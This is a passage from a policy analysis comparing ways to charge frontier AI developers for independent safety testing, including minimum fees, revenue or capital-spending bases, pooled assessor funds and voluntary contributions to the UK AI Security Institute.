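The minimum fee is simple, covers internal models and reflects the fixed cost of testing any developer. But a $4 million minimum, which would be negligible for Alphabet, could be a serious expense for a new developer. ARI's proposal applies to developers that have trained a frontier model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. For a company just above that threshold, the minimum fee would be about 4% of its training budget. Khan similarly argues that the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint could act as a tollbooth for start-ups trying to reach the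 frontier. A regulator could start the minimum at a few hundred thousand dollars and raise it with training spending.

The research test matches the fee more closely to frontier work. In the example it triples Meta's fee, because Meta spends heavily on models that bring in little identifiable revenue. As with the FRONTIER Act's thresholds, a developer would have to separate its research costs from its other costs, and it could lower its fee by calling a training run a product cost. It also seems odd to charge a developer more for spending on safety research. A regulator might exclude that spending, but would then have to define it.

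On balance, a fee based on AI revenue, with a modest minimum, looks easier to run. Research spending would be more useful as a threshold than as a fee base.

Neither change would make a foreign developer pay if it published an open model but had no business in the country. The regulator might still want to test that model. If it spent $10 million of its $100 million budget on such tests, fee payers would be funding checks on their competitors. The government could reasonably pay for those tests from taxes, along with AISI's general research and advice to ministers.

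### Published proposals for pooled funding

A few proposals would have developers pay for testing without each paying its own tester directly. The one with the clearest formula bases the fee on capital spending rather than revenue. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company could pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them.

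Their main concern is independence. They cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it, and overlooked signs of fraud. An assessor paid by the fund has less reason to please the developer it assesses, though developers could still pressure the fund if their contributions were voluntary.

Capital spending is an awkward base, because it depends on whether a developer owns its computers or rents them. Suppose two developers each use $20 billion of computing a year. One builds its own data centres and pays the fund $10 million. The other rents from a cloud company, records the rent as an operating cost and might pay nothing. The fund would need to count rented computing too, without also charging the cloud company for the same machines.

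A fixed rate is also not tied to the cost of testing. If six companies each paid between $10 million and $50 million, the fund would receive $60 million to $300 million. It might have to turn away work in one year and have money left over in another. Recalculating the rate each year, as Ofcom does, would solve this.

ARI's plan would begin with government examiners and add accredited private ones if a strong enough market developed. Developers would pay the private examiners through a fund that the regulator runs, and no examiner could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. ARI gives no formula for dividing the fees among developers. It may not need one for the private examinations, since each developer could pay into the fund for its own. The government examiners would still have shared costs, and ARI asks for dedicated funding for them but doesn't say how developers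 might share it.

OpenAI's blueprint leaves CAISI's funding to Congress and has developers hire their own auditors. Khan questions whether a private market is necessary for only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government assessors might be quicker to set up and more independent. Using government assessors would remove the conflict of interest in developers choosing their own auditors, but the government would then pay for all the audits. If Congress wanted developers to cover that cost, it would have to decide how to divide it among them.

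Some companies already contribute voluntarily. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million to AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI behave as intended, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Microsoft and others also contributed, bringing the total to over £27 million. OpenAI and Anthropic have separately offered up to £200 million of model credits to a new UK biosecurity laboratory. Voluntary contributions don't require a definition of revenue, but a testing body that relied on them could not make a reluctant developer pay.
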